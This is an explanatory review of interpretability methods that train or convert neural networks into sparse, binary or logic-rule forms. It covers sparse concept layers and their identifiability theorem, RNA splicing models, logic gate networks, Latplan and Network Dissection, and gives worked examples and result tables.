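For each position and channel, g produces a score z. The layer subtracts a threshold t and replaces negative results with zero:

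m = ReLU(z − t)

With t = 1.8, scores of 0.4, 2.1 and 3.0 become 0, 0.3 and 1.2. The marks therefore vary in strength, and the layer is sparse but not binary. This layer is easier to train than a hard step because its slope above the threshold is 1, so the program doesn't need a substitute slope.

The program updates t without gradient descent. For each channel, it finds the score that only a fraction δ (the target density) of the entries exceed, and moves t a tenth of the way towards it. At the final density, a batch of ten images should contain only about five marks per channel, so the program pools batches until the expected count per channel reaches ten.

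Because each channel has its own threshold, all channels have about the same number of marks. When Gupta and colleagues tried a single threshold for the whole layer, some channels came to represent several digits. Equal numbers of marks suit a task where the digits are about equally common, but they could be a poor fit for concepts that differ widely in frequency.

If training starts at the final density, the network barely learns the task. Two attempts ended with errors of 68% and 71%. The program therefore starts with a high density δ and lowers it by a quarter at a time. After every 200,000 training images, it measures accuracy, the share of exactly right answers on a separate set of images. If accuracy is above a target, the program cuts δ and sets the target to that accuracy. Between checks, the target falls by two percentage points. For example, if accuracy is stuck at 96% and the target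 is 97%, the program leaves δ alone. By the next check the target has fallen to 95%, so the program cuts δ and resets the target to 96%. Reducing the density ten-thousandfold takes 32 cuts.

In the first version of the paper, Gupta and colleagues offer a likely reason why removing the weakest marks should leave the right ones. Even early in training, when most marks were false, the strongest mark on a digit was in the right channel far more often than chance would predict. A higher threshold therefore removes marks that are more likely to be wrong than right.

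The layer also needs batch normalisation, which rescales the scores using their average and spread over a batch. Without it, the best of nine runs had an error of 71%. Gupta and colleagues believe it helps by letting gradients reach scores below the threshold. Every score affects the average and spread, so even a score that produces no mark slightly influences the loss.

### Accurate answers from meaningless marks

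A more common way to make a layer sparse is an L1 penalty, which adds the total strength of the marks, multiplied by a weight, to the loss. Gupta and colleagues trained the same network with this penalty for comparison.

| | Density | Error in answers | False marks | Digits missed | Marks confused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, weight 0.1 | 37% | 0.68% | 99.99% | 0% | 50% |
| L1, weight 1 | 4.6% | 2.85% | 99.90% | 0% | 48% |
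| L1, weight 2 | 0.021% | 70.3% | 91.3% | 58% | 46% |
| L1, weight 10 | 0.028% | 73.2% | 97.6% | 85% | 34% |
| Sparling | 0.005% | 0.74% | 1.48% | 0.42% | 1.16% |

The first row shows why a network's accuracy is a poor measure of its intermediate layer. That network was slightly more accurate than Sparling's, but nearly all of its marks lay outside the digits, and half of the strongest marks on digits were in the wrong channel. A layer with 37,000 active entries can pass on the information in a great many ways, very few of which look like a map of digits.

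The second row shows that ordinary sparsity isn't enough either. A layer with 95% zeros would count as sparse in most of the literature, but here it has about a thousand times as many active entries as there are digits. With heavier penalties, the network stopped learning the task before the marks became rare enough. Another standard penalty, which pushes the average activation towards a target, never brought the density below 0.1%.

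### The identifiability theorem

In 2023, Gupta and colleagues hypothesised that if the true map and the learned one are both local and sparse, and the network answers correctly, then the two maps should match. The version published at the ICLR conference in 2026 proves a theorem to this effect, with extra conditions.

Let g* be the true function from an input to its map of concepts, h* the true function from the map to the answer, and ĝ and ĥ the two halves of the trained network. Let E be the share of inputs that the network answers wrongly, and E_m the share of marks that are wrong after matching channels to concepts. The Motif Identifiability Theorem states that if ĝ is local and has the same density as g*, then for every ε > 0

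E(ĥ ∘ ĝ) < ε  ⟹  E_m(ĝ) < kε

where k is a constant that depends on the task but not on the trained weights. In words, a network with the right number of marks and few wrong answers must have few wrong marks.

The densities must match because a network with spare marks could leave a digit unmarked and encode it in a pattern of marks elsewhere. The theorem also makes three assumptions about the data.

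*Marks do not overlap.* Each concept has a cell of positions around it, and two cells in the same input never overlap.

*Marks are sufficient.* Once the true marks m are fixed, the pixels of each concept are an independent draw from the patches of its kind, and the remaining pixels are an independent draw from a background with the same statistics everywhere:

P(x | m) = P × P(patch 1) × P(patch 2) × …

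The handwriting of a 3 therefore can't depend on whether there is a 7 elsewhere. Gupta and colleagues show why the background has to be uniform by imagining an extra digit that always appears on the left of the image and isn't part of the answer. On a uniform background, ĝ has to mark this digit like any other, because nothing in the window shows that it is on the left. If the left side is always darker, ĝ can use the darkness to leave the digit unmarked, which makes the map wrong even though every answer is right.

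*Marks are necessary.* Deleting a mark, or changing it to another kind, must change the answer in a reasonable share of cases, and the altered map must also occur in the data. The number α measures how much of the data can be paired this way. Gupta and colleagues prove that α is above 0.25 for the digit task. If altered maps were extremely rare, a network might always give the most common answer, be wrong on one in 10,000 inputs, and never place a correct mark.

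The assumption also requires that the exact positions of marks can vary, which rules out codes like the earlier one with even and odd columns.

The proof assumes that many marks are wrong and shows that this leads to wrong answers. Because the total number of marks is right, every extra mark in one place means that one is missing elsewhere. Counting then shows that ĝ must often miss some kind of digit altogether, or often use one channel for two kinds, such as 3 and 7, or both.

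Whether ĝ makes such a mistake depends only on the pixels near the digit. By the sufficiency assumption, those pixels have the same statistics wherever the digit occurs and whatever surrounds it. The mistake must therefore be about equally common in every arrangement of digits, so it can't be confined to images where it would do no harm.

Two images can be identical except that one has a 3 where the other has a 7. If ĝ marks both digits in the same channel, the two maps are the same, so ĥ gives both images the same answer. But the correct answers differ, so ĥ is wrong on at least one image. If ĝ instead misses the 3, the same argument applies to a pair in which the second image has empty background in place of the 3. The necessity assumption ensures that such pairs are common enough to raise the error in the answers to ε.

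### How much the theorem guarantees

The constant k turns out to be enormous. Its formula is

k = 16 × c² × A × n(n − 1) / (N × α²)

where N is the average number of concepts per input, c is the average number of the most common kind, A is the number of positions in a cell and n is the number of channels. In the digit task N is 4.5, c is 0.45 and n is 10. With cells of 33 × 33 positions and α = 0.25, k is about 1.1 million. To guarantee that fewer than 10% of the marks are wrong, the network could give no more than one wrong answer in about 11 million. Even if α were 1, its highest possible value, k would be about 70,000.

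The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about the networks that Gupta and colleagues trained. It does show that the marks must approach the true ones as the error approaches zero, and it identifies the conditions that matter. In the digit task, the errors in the marks were only about twice the error in the answers, which suggests that the worst case is far from typical.

The proof also treats each mark as either present or absent, but marks in the trained layer vary in strength. If ĝ uses one channel for both 3 and 7, it can give the 3 a strength of 0.4 and the 7 a strength of 0.9. ĥ can then tell the two maps apart, and the proof no longer works. This is plausible because the marks needed about 16 levels of strength to preserve the network's accuracy, and ten levels are enough to give each digit its own. The networks trained with a single threshold may have done something similar. In the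 first version of the paper, their answers were fairly accurate even though some channels stood for several digits, so ĥ must have distinguished those digits by the strengths or exact positions of their marks.

A binary layer would close this loophole. Rounding the strengths also did less harm as density fell, which suggests that very sparse networks rely on the strengths less. But the strengths also help people interpret the layer. Sparling's density was about 10% above the minimum, and most of the extra marks were on digits that already had one. A person can keep the strongest mark on each digit and ignore the rest. In a binary layer, all of these marks would be 1, and if they were in different channels, a person couldn't tell which one was right.

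### Formulas and speech

Gupta and colleagues also tried two harder tasks. In the first, the network converts a noisy image of an algebraic formula into the LaTeX code for it. Here g has 32 channels and, because the symbols vary in size, a larger window of 65 × 65 pixels. In the second task, the network converts a recording of five to ten spoken digits over background noise into the written number. It was trained on 51 speakers and tested on nine others.

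False marks and confused marks averaged below 10% in both tasks, and the speech network placed no false marks. As a benchmark, Gupta and colleagues trained similar networks directly on labelled examples of single symbols or spoken digits, and measured the networks' error rates when recognising one symbol or digit at a time.

| | Learned from final answers | Learned from labelled concepts |
|---|---|---|
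| Digits in a circle | 1.24% | 0.01% |
| Formulas | 6.55% | 0.12% |
| Formulas, leaving out + and brackets | 2.96% | 0.10% |
| Speech, familiar speakers | 5.41% | 0.61% |
| Speech, new speakers | 8.01% | 4.28% |

Direct labels are clearly better where they exist. The near-zero errors for images overstate how well they work, though, because the test symbols were the same as those used in training. The comparison on new speakers is fairer, and there, learning from final answers produced about twice as many errors as learning from direct labels.

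The formula network missed many symbols, and in the run examined in detail it never marked a fraction bar. It marked brackets only some of the time, and other runs treated plus signs similarly. Gupta and colleagues explain this by the necessity assumption. If one expression sits directly above another, the code must be a fraction, so h can infer this from the positions of the other symbols. Marking the bar makes no difference to the answer, so training doesn't push g to mark it. A person reading the layer would wrongly conclude that g can't detect fraction bars, or that the image has none.

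These scores measure whether g finds the concepts, but not whether h uses them as a person would expect. The editing test described earlier checks this, and the answers changed as expected in most cases for all three tasks.

### The price in accuracy

As density falls during a training run, the answers get worse but the marks get better. Extra marks give h more information, including hints about doubtful cases, while a tighter limit forces g to classify each smudge as a digit or not. The marks improve only very late in the run. At two or three times the final density, confusion was often much higher, even though such a layer would still be more than 99.98% zeros.

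Across separate runs the relationship was reversed, and networks with more accurate answers tended to have less confused marks. A researcher who doesn't know the true concepts can therefore train several networks to the same density and keep the one with the most accurate answers. This doesn't help with choosing the density, because less sparse networks usually give more accurate answers.

Training can also be slow. A run on a single graphics processor took about 4 hours for digits, 5 days for speech and 14 days for formulas.

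To find out where accuracy is lost, Gupta and colleagues froze g, removed the threshold and trained h further on all of g's scores. The network became nearly as accurate as one that had never had a sparse layer. This shows that g still computes most of the useful information and that the loss happens at the threshold. They conclude that the method reduces performance only slightly overall. But the retrained network is harder to check than the sparse one, because it no longer answers from the marks alone. Its h also receives the 99.995% of scores that had been set to zero.

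### What a small window prevents

In the digit task, g couldn't encode the final answer in the position of a mark, as L2X's selector did. A mark near the top of the image couldn't depend on a digit near the bottom, so no mark could encode the order of the whole circle. Because the filters were the same everywhere, g also couldn't use different codes for the left and right of the image, except near the edges.

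The small window also guarantees that an area far from every mark affected the answer only by not producing a mark, which isn't guaranteed when the selector reads the whole image.

The protection weakens as the window grows. A 17 × 17 window covers most of an MNIST digit, so if the task were to name one such digit, g could identify it and pass the answer to h as a single mark. For formulas, a 65 × 65 window could include neighbouring symbols, although the results were similar with a 33 × 33 window. The scoring also wouldn't detect information encoded in small shifts of the marks, since it accepts a mark anywhere on the digit.

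Locality also rules out some useful concepts. A local layer can mark every 3, but it can't mark the largest digit in the picture, because which digit is largest depends on the others.

### RNA splicing, where the assumptions fail

After a cell copies a gene into RNA, it splices the RNA by cutting out stretches called introns and joining the remaining pieces, called exons. Proteins that bind to short sequences in the RNA influence where the cuts fall. Splicing therefore has a real intermediate map of which protein binds where, and biologists can partly measure it.

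Gupta, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Improved modeling of RNA-binding protein motifs in an interpretable neural model*, trained a network to predict the cuts through a sparse map with one channel for each of 79 proteins. Laboratory measurements supplied a starting motif for each protein, the sequence pattern it prefers. The network could adjust the scores, but it could only choose among the 0.36% of positions that best fitted the starting motif, and it kept half of these.

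The researchers chose the final density of 0.18% by calculating how sparse the map had to be to stop h from reconstructing the RNA sequence. If h could reconstruct it, h could predict the cuts by some opaque route, without relying on what the marks mean. A letter of RNA has four possible values and so carries at most 2 bits. With 79 channels and up to 2.8 bits in the strength of each mark, a density of 0.18% limits the map to about 1.90 bits per letter, just below the researchers' limit of 1.91. The bound is loose, since a network trained to rebuild the sequence from the marks got only 59% of the letters right.

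Adjusting the motifs raised the share of splice sites predicted correctly from 65.3% to 78.6%, though SpliceAI, an opaque network for the same task, was still more accurate. The adjusted marks might have described protein binding better, or training might have produced a private code between the two halves of the network. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers gave the adjusted marks to the h they had trained with the unadjusted motifs. This h had not been trained on any code in the adjusted marks, yet its accuracy rose from about 68% to 71%, so at least part of the improvement came from marks that kept their original meaning. The adjusted network's own h was more accurate than this, and the swap can't show whether some of that extra accuracy depended on a code.

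This experiment is also the closest one here to a test of binarising a concept map. Before the swap, Gupta and colleagues set every mark to 1 and retrained h. Accuracy fell by 1.2–2.9% with the adjusted motifs and was unchanged with the original ones. The strengths of the adjusted marks therefore carried some useful information, but most of what h needed was in their positions. The test is imperfect because h also received graded scores for how much each place in the RNA resembled a splice site.

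Independent measurements of binding in living cells were available for 18 of the proteins. In exons, the adjusted motifs achieved about half the improvement that the same type of network made when trained directly on such measurements. In introns, they achieved about a tenth. The network with the adjusted motifs had never used these data, so this is good evidence that learning to predict the cuts moved the marks towards real binding sites.

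*Sparling* includes four runs that learned the binding sites from the cuts alone, without the starting motifs, and the results were much weaker. Splicing breaks at least two of the theorem's assumptions, because binding sites can overlap and the RNA doesn't divide neatly into independent patches and background. The networks still predicted the cuts reasonably well. Compared with random marks, their marks were more often in the right protein's channel but missed more of the real binding sites, apparently because g placed several marks on the same site.

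Another option is to restrict the form of g. *Deciphering RNA splicing logic with interpretable machine learning* (2023) describes a network built to be interpretable that predicted splicing about as accurately as two standard neural networks. Gupta and colleagues point out that models of this kind can learn motifs without being given any, but that they limit each motif detector to a single convolutional layer. This limit makes the detector readable but rules out concepts as variable as a handwritten digit.

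### Photographs and ordinary text

Natural images would break all three assumptions. Objects hide one another, and concepts nest (an eye is part of a face, which is part of a person), so their cells overlap. The same light falls on everything in a photograph, and cows tend to stand on grass, so the patches and background aren't independent. Necessity fails most badly when the answer is a single label. If a dog would still be labelled "dog" without its ears or tail, the network can answer correctly without marking either.

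Text has similar problems. A single word can express several concepts, and neighbouring words leave no space between their cells. A word's meaning may also depend on a sentence several paragraphs earlier, outside any small window. Widening the window to the whole text would include that sentence but remove the protection against codes.

The right density is also unknown. In the digit task, the researchers knew that an image contains 4.5 digits on average, and they chose ten channels because there are ten digits. Nobody knows how many concepts an average photograph contains. A rough guess may not be good enough, because confusion can rise sharply when density is only two or three times too high.

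The three successful tasks are also easier than they first appear, because their answers name nearly all the concepts in the input. The sequence 072634 contains no positions, but it lists exactly which six digits are in the image, and a transcript does the same for a recording. The network has to work out where the digits are and what they look like, but not which distinctions matter. In splicing, where the answer gives only the positions of the cuts and doesn't name any proteins, the marks were much less reliable.

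A task whose answer doesn't reveal the list of digits, such as giving only the sum of the digits in the circle, would separate these explanations. Deleting any digit except 0, or changing a digit into another, would still change the sum. By the theorem, accurate networks should therefore learn to mark every digit except the zeros. If they didn't, the success of the original task would be due more to its unusually informative answers than to sparsity and locality.

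## Can a binary layer be written out as logical rules?

Even when the marks in a layer match real concepts, the network h that turns them into an answer may be opaque, as it is in the digit task. Binary units offer a way around this. A unit that reads k binary inputs can receive only 2ᵏ different patterns, so a program can try them all and record the outputs in a truth table. This table describes the unit completely, however complicated its arithmetic. Four inputs give 16 rows, but thirty give 1,073,741,824. Sparse activations shorten the table, because if at most two of the thirty inputs can be on at once, only 1 + 30 + 435 = 466 rows can occur.

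### From a table to a rule

*A Scalable, Interpretable, Verifiable & Differentiable Logic Gate Convolutional Neural Network Architecture* (Benamira, Guérand and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a unit that multiplies four binary inputs, x₀, x₁, x₂ and x₃, by the weights 10, −1, 3 and −5, then outputs 1 if the total is above zero. These are the totals and outputs for all 16 input patterns.

| x₀, x₁ | x₂, x₃ = 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
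|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 → 0 | −5 → 0 | 3 → 1 | −2 → 0 |
| 0, 1 | −1 → 0 | −6 → 0 | 2 → 1 | −3 → 0 |
| 1, 0 | 10 → 1 | 5 → 1 | 13 → 1 | 8 → 1 |
| 1, 1 | 9 → 1 | 4 → 1 | 12 → 1 | 7 → 1 |

The Quine–McCluskey algorithm shortens such a table by merging patterns that have the same output and differ in one input. The patterns 0010 and 0110 both give 1, for example, so x₁ makes no difference there. Repeating this leaves

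x₀ OR (x₂ AND NOT x₃)

The input x₁ drops out of the rule because its weight of −1 is never enough to move the total across zero. Someone who looked only at the weights could easily think x₁ mattered.

Suppose the four inputs record whether a person went to university, is married, was born in the US and was born in France, and the unit's rule is "went to university, or was born in the US and not in France". Nobody is born in both countries, so Benamira and colleagues mark the truth-table rows where both are true as "don't care", which lets the algorithm choose whichever output makes the rule shorter. This shortens the rule to "went to university or was born in the US". The shortened rule is equivalent to the unit only if no record lists both countries. If a clerk ticks both by mistake for someone who didn't go to university, the unit outputs 0 but the shortened rule gives 1.

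### Growing a small network one unit at a time

Incomes and ages are not binary, so a network has to turn them into bits first. In *Seeking Interpretability and Explainability in Binary Activated Neural Networks*, Leblanc and Germain use hidden units that each compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold. Their networks predict numbers, such as house prices, from tables of data. Leblanc and Germain keep the networks small by building them one unit at a time instead of training a large network and cutting it down.

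For each new unit, the algorithm first runs a Lasso regression, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero, so that the unit uses few features. It then tries every threshold that divides the training examples differently and picks the one that leaves the target values on each side as similar as possible. It sets the unit's output weight to predict the average target on each side, subtracts that prediction from the targets, and fits the next unit to the remainder. Each new unit lowers the training error. The algorithm also tries replacing old units, and it stops when the error on separate data no longer improves. It doesn't use gradients, so it doesn't need the substitute slopes that hard steps usually require.

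One network for house prices has five hidden units and uses three of the eight available features:

```
price = 1.00
      + 1.27  if income > 65.46
      + 1.01  if income + 0.59 × house age > 63.56
      + 0.60  if income > 28.20
      + 0.36  if bedrooms > 622
      + 0.27  if house age > 20
```

Each example is a block of houses, described by its median income in thousands of dollars, its median house age and its total number of bedrooms. A block with an income of 30, a house age of 25 and 500 bedrooms gets 1.00 + 0.60 + 0.27 = 1.87. Leblanc and Germain grew the network until it was more accurate than a decision tree with three levels of questions, and they argue the network is easier to follow because each unit adds its own fixed amount.

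Leblanc and Germain also rank the parts of a network by Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is its average effect on the prediction across all possible orders of revealing the features. The calculation normally covers every subset of features, so each extra feature doubles the work. Leblanc and Germain treat each hidden unit separately and consider only the features it reads, so a unit that reads two of eight features requires 4 subsets instead of 256. For each subset, they measure how often revealing a feature flips the unit, and multiply this by the size of the unit's output weight. Adding up the results in different ways gives the importance of each input, each hidden unit or each weight between them.

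The accuracy tests compared the greedy algorithm with five other ways of training binarised networks on eleven datasets. It had the lowest error on six. The table shows some of the results, with the best of the other methods for comparison.

| Dataset | Greedy: squared error | Greedy: width × layers | Best other: squared error | Best other: width × layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chickenpox cases | 224 | 3 × 1 | 214 | 500 × 3 |
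| Diabetes | 3,756 | 6 × 1 | 8,811 | 500 × 2 |
| Solar flares | 0.66 | 13 × 1 | 0.71 | 100 × 2 |
| Housing | 0.32 | 158 × 1 | 1.65 | 100 × 2 |
| Power plant | 17.2 | 187 × 2 | 16.7 | 1,000 × 2 |
| Hourly bike rentals | 3,574 | 259 × 2 | 1,712 | 1,000 × 2 |

The networks are clearly smaller, and on the chickenpox data three units did nearly as well as three layers of 500. The large wins are less convincing, because all the other methods did surprisingly badly on some datasets, including diabetes. The housing result also came from a network of 158 units, whereas the network that Leblanc and Germain present as readable has five, so the evidence for accuracy and readability comes from different networks.

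### Truth tables inside larger networks

In *Truth Table Net*, Benamira, Peyrin and colleagues build image classifiers from small truth tables. Each filter uses a small network with real-valued weights to turn at most 16 input bits into one output bit, so it can learn tables that a single threshold can't produce, such as "exactly one of these two inputs is on". Training uses a straight-through estimator. A program then runs every input pattern through each filter, which takes less than a millisecond even for 65,536 patterns, and the resulting table replaces the weights. For filters with up to 12 inputs, the program can also find the shortest formula in a standard form. A final layer adds up the bits as weighted votes for each class.

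Larger tables made the classifier more accurate. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 77.5% with 4 inputs per table to 84.3% with 12 and 89.1% with 24, although a table for 24 inputs has 16.8 million rows. These networks began with an ordinary layer of real-valued filters. In a similar comparison with 12-input tables, accuracy was 84.6% with that first layer and 70.8% without it. The layer makes the rules harder to interpret because they refer to the outputs of unnamed filters instead of to pixels. The 41.6% accuracy on ImageNet, with 16-input tables, also depended on such a layer.

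In tabular data, the inputs already have names. *Neural Network-Based Rule Models With Truth Tables* (Benamira, Guérand and colleagues, 2023) compares its rules with those of other methods on Adult, a set of census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The total length of a rule set is the sum of the sizes of all its rules.

| Model | Accuracy | Rules | Total length |
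|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised linear model over rules | 85.2% | 16 | 23 |
| Truth-table network, large | 85.1% | 288 | 22,896 |
| Truth-table network, small | 84.2% | 130 | 673 |
| Decision tree | 83.7% | 398 | 316,410 |

The truth-table rules reproduce their network's answers exactly, apart from a small loss when the program removes near-duplicates. But a simpler model was just as accurate with 16 rules, and Benamira and colleagues acknowledge that the simpler model offers a better trade-off. On a genetic dataset with 23,689 features, their network translated into 9,472 rules that were 83.5% accurate, compared with 83.3% for a plain linear model.

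Short sets of rules proved useful. After reading the rules of one network trained on the Adult dataset, the researchers changed some and added another by hand, which raised the network's accuracy from 83.6% to 84.6%. They also found a rule that depended on the person's country of birth and would probably work badly in South America.

### Networks of logic gates

The smallest useful tables have two inputs and four rows, so there are only 2⁴ = 16 of them, including AND, OR and XOR ("exactly one is on"). *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2022) introduced networks in which every unit is one of these 16 logic gates. The wiring is random and fixed, and training only chooses the gates, using the weighted blends described earlier. Allowing values between 0 and 1 makes the gates differentiable, with AND becoming a × b and XOR becoming a + b − 2ab. To score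 each class, the network counts the ones in that class's own group of outputs.

The main aim was speed, and the finished networks classified over a million MNIST images per second on one processor core. But random wiring worked badly for photographs. In *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2024) arranged the gates in small trees that each read a few bits from one area, and applied the same trees at every position. They also set each gate to start by passing on one of its inputs unchanged, which let them train deeper networks.

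| Network | Images | Accuracy | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic gates, random wiring | MNIST | 98.5% | 384,000 |
| Truth tables, 6 inputs | MNIST | 98.3% | 188,000 |
| Logic gates, random wiring | CIFAR-10 | 62.1% | 5.1 million |
| Truth tables, 12 inputs | CIFAR-10 | 70.8% | 189 million |
| Logic gates, convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 86.3% | 61 million |

The truth-table gate count for MNIST leaves out the final layer, which would add 2.9 million gates. Each gate in the convolutional network is trivial to understand, but reading all 61 million at one per second would take almost two years. The layers are binary and laid out like the image, but they are not sparse, since about half of the outputs in the block examined were ones.

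A program can still analyse a circuit that is too long for a person to read. *Truth Table Net* checks robustness with a SAT solver, which searches for true and false values that satisfy a formula. Here the formula describes a small change to an image that changes the classifier's answer. If no values satisfy it, the classifier is provably robust for that image. The check took 0.06 seconds on average for MNIST, compared with 96 seconds for a leading tool on ordinary networks. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) uses the same approach to check logic gate networks for fairness as well as robustness.

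Later work has tried to make these networks larger and more flexible. In *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that as they widened a convolutional network, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 levelled off and its gate trees became more alike. On average, the gates of two trees differed in 3.05 truth-table entries at a width of 128, but only 1.86 at 512. This measure ignores which inputs the gates read, so trees that look alike may still detect different things. To address the redundancy, they used a small logic circuit to choose one group of trees for each input. This improved accuracy, but a person would have to understand that circuit to know which rules apply.

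Other successors change the wiring or the gates. *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks* (2026) gives every gate direct access to the original input, so deep gates can read some bits with a known meaning. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) builds on a version that learns its wiring and the thresholds that turn continuous inputs into bits. *WARP Logic Neural Networks* (2026) looks for a more compact way to train gates with more inputs. The original method needs one trainable number for every possible truth table, or 16 for two inputs, 65,536 for four and over four billion for five.

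Two further methods are designed around readable rules. *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (Perreault, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) trains networks of AND, OR and NOT operations that form IF-THEN rules for tabular data, including medical records. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (2026) first learns a logical circuit from part of a truth table, then converts it into an ordinary neural network that gives the same answer as the circuit for every binary input. If the network is trained further, its answers can start to differ from the circuit's.

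### How the rules multiply

A layer of W units that each read k bits can be written out as W truth tables of 2ᵏ rows each. The number of tables grows in proportion to the layer's width, but every table doubles in length when each unit gets one more input. In a fully connected layer, k is the width of the layer below, so if that layer is wide, the tables are too long to write out even when it is binarised. The connections need to be sparse too.

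On tabular data, each filter of a truth-table network produces a separate rule at every position, because the columns at each position have different meanings. *Neural Network-Based Rule Models With Truth Tables* estimates that a rule with k inputs takes an average of k × 2ᵏ⁻¹ logic operations before simplification, since about half of the truth table's rows output 1 and each of those rows has k conditions. That comes to 32 operations for 4 inputs, 2,304 for 9 and 524,288 for 16.

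The number of tables also grows in proportion to the number of layers, as long as each rule refers only to the layer below. A rule written in terms of the original input can be much longer. Suppose a network outputs 1 when an odd number of its 30 inputs are on. A tree of 29 XOR gates can compute this, but as a list of alternatives, each stating the required value of some inputs, the same rule has 2²⁹, or about 537 million, entries. No two entries can merge, because changing any one input always changes the answer. The tree is far shorter, but to follow it a person has to work out what the intermediate bits mean, such as "an odd number of the first four inputs are on".

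Leblanc and Germain point out that in a network with binary activations throughout, the first layer divides the inputs into groups that later hidden layers can merge but not split. The width of the first layer therefore limits how many different outputs the network can give.

### Converting a trained language model

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate*, convert trained language models into logic circuits. In each circuit, every token has one of a limited set of states. In each block, the circuit selects other tokens for a token to attend to, and rules determine that token's next state from the states of the selected tokens. At the end, the circuit adds up whole-number votes for each class. The researchers find the rules by recording what the original network does on training data. They work backwards from the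 output, merging states that the later blocks treat alike.

Two ways of selecting tokens were tested on identifying the emotion in a tweet. One compares whole-number scores and keeps the highest. The other uses a learned rule, so every step before the final vote is a rule.

| | DistilGPT2 | BERT, first six blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 74.7% | 80.0% |
| Circuit that compares scores | 67.7% | 71.1% |
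| Circuit that selects by rule | 56.4% | 61.8% |
| Bag of words | 64.0% | 63.8% |

A bag of words, which adds up a weight for each word or word piece and ignores their order, beat the circuit that relied most on rules. The circuit that compares scores did better, but on four other language tasks it led the bag of words by only 2 to 2.5 points on average.

A reading of the circuit is exact for every decision the circuit makes, as Li and colleagues emphasise, but the circuit isn't equivalent to the original network. They fitted it only to examples that the original classified correctly, so it is a poor guide to the original's mistakes. They also treat any pattern that never occurred in the training data as "don't care". In the birthplace example, a person had a reason to rule those rows out, but here the only reason is their absence from the data, so the rules may be wrong about how the original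 would handle an unusual sentence.

### Bits as propositions for a planner

Rules over bits can also be useful when nobody knows what the bits mean. A classical planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. It describes each state by a list of propositions that are true or false, such as "tile 3 is in the top left corner", and each action by the propositions it requires and changes. People normally write these descriptions by hand, but in 2018 Asai and Fukunaga introduced Latplan, which learns them from pictures.

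Latplan trains an autoencoder on unlabelled images of a puzzle, such as a sliding-tile puzzle. The autoencoder's middle layer consists of binary units trained with the Gumbel-softmax method, and each bit serves as a proposition. Pairs of images from before and after a move show which bits the move changes. The planner searches for moves that lead from the starting image's code to the goal image's code. The decoder then turns each code along the way into a picture, so a person can check the plan by eye without interpreting the bits.

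Asai and Kajino found in 2019 that some of the bits were unstable, meaning they could change between two nearly identical images of the same state. This hardly affects an autoencoder, because the decoder can learn to ignore a bit it doesn't need. But a planner treats two codes that differ in one bit as different states. Five unstable bits can give the same arrangement of tiles 32 different codes. The planner may then reach the right arrangement but fail to match it to the goal, or reject a legal move because the move seems to require a bit that happened to be on in the training images.

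The zero-suppressed autoencoder adds a penalty for every 1 in the code, so a bit that doesn't help rebuild the image settles at 0. Planners use a similar convention, the closed-world assumption, under which any proposition not listed as true is treated as false. The sparser codes were more stable and compact, and Latplan solved more problems with them. The earlier code was already binary, so the improvement came from sparsity.

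A stable bit can still have an obscure meaning. For example, it might be on when tile 3 is in the top row or tile 5 is next to the gap. A rule containing that bit would be exact but tell a person little about the puzzle. Benamira and colleagues note the same limitation in truth-table networks, whose rules are interpretable only if the input features are. With Latplan's decoder, a researcher can investigate a bit's meaning by flipping it and comparing the two pictures. If the change depends on the other bits, as it would for the bit in this example, the bit has no simple meaning of its own.

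## What can be learned by binarising a trained network's activations?

Most networks that people want to understand have no binarised layer, and retraining one to add it would produce a different network. The alternative is to record the existing network's activations on many inputs and turn only the recorded copy into zeros and ones. This does not reduce the network's accuracy or require substitute gradients. Training also does not reward hiding information in the binary pattern, because no later layer receives it. But for the same reason, the zeros and ones may not contain everything the later layers use.

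### Matching units to labelled concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) used this approach in *Network Dissection* to find which units of an image classifier respond to things people have names for. They assembled Broden, a collection of images with pixels labelled for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, objects and object parts. A unit here is one channel of a convolutional layer, so it produces a small map of activations for each image.

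The program first runs all the images through the network and finds the threshold that only 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed. It then enlarges each of the unit's activation maps to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which fills the new positions with weighted averages of their neighbours. Positions that reach the threshold become 1 and the rest become 0. Finally, the program compares this mask with the labelled mask for each concept and scores the match by intersection over union (IoU), the number of positions where both masks have a 1 divided by the number where at least one does.

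In this made-up example, the threshold is 5 and the concept is a lamp.

```
activations   enlarged              unit's mask   lamp
0 2 0         0   1   2   1   0     0 0 0 0 0     0 0 0 0 0
2 8 6         1   3   5   4   3     0 0 1 0 0     0 0 1 1 0
0 4 2         2   5   8   7   6     0 1 1 1 1     0 0 1 1 0
              1   3.5 6   5   4     0 0 1 1 0     0 0 1 1 0
              0   2   4   3   2     0 0 0 0 0     0 0 1 1 0
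```

The unit's mask has 7 ones and the lamp's mask has 8. They share 5, so 10 positions have a 1 in at least one mask, and the IoU is 5/10 = 0.5. The real score adds up the shared positions and the positions in at least one mask over the whole collection, then divides the first total by the second. The concept with the highest score becomes the unit's label, and the unit counts as a detector if that score is above 0.04. Even a good match can score low, because the unit's mask covers only about 0.5% of all positions. A concept that covers 5% of them could not score above 0.1 even if all the ones in the unit's mask fell on it.

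The masks are binary, sparse and input-shaped, but it is the researchers' threshold that makes them sparse, not anything the network learned.

To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed people the image patches that most strongly activated each unit of AlexNet. In the last convolutional layer, people accepted 71% of the automatic labels as descriptions of the patches, compared with 91% of labels written by other people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of the human ones, because Broden had few names for simple patterns.

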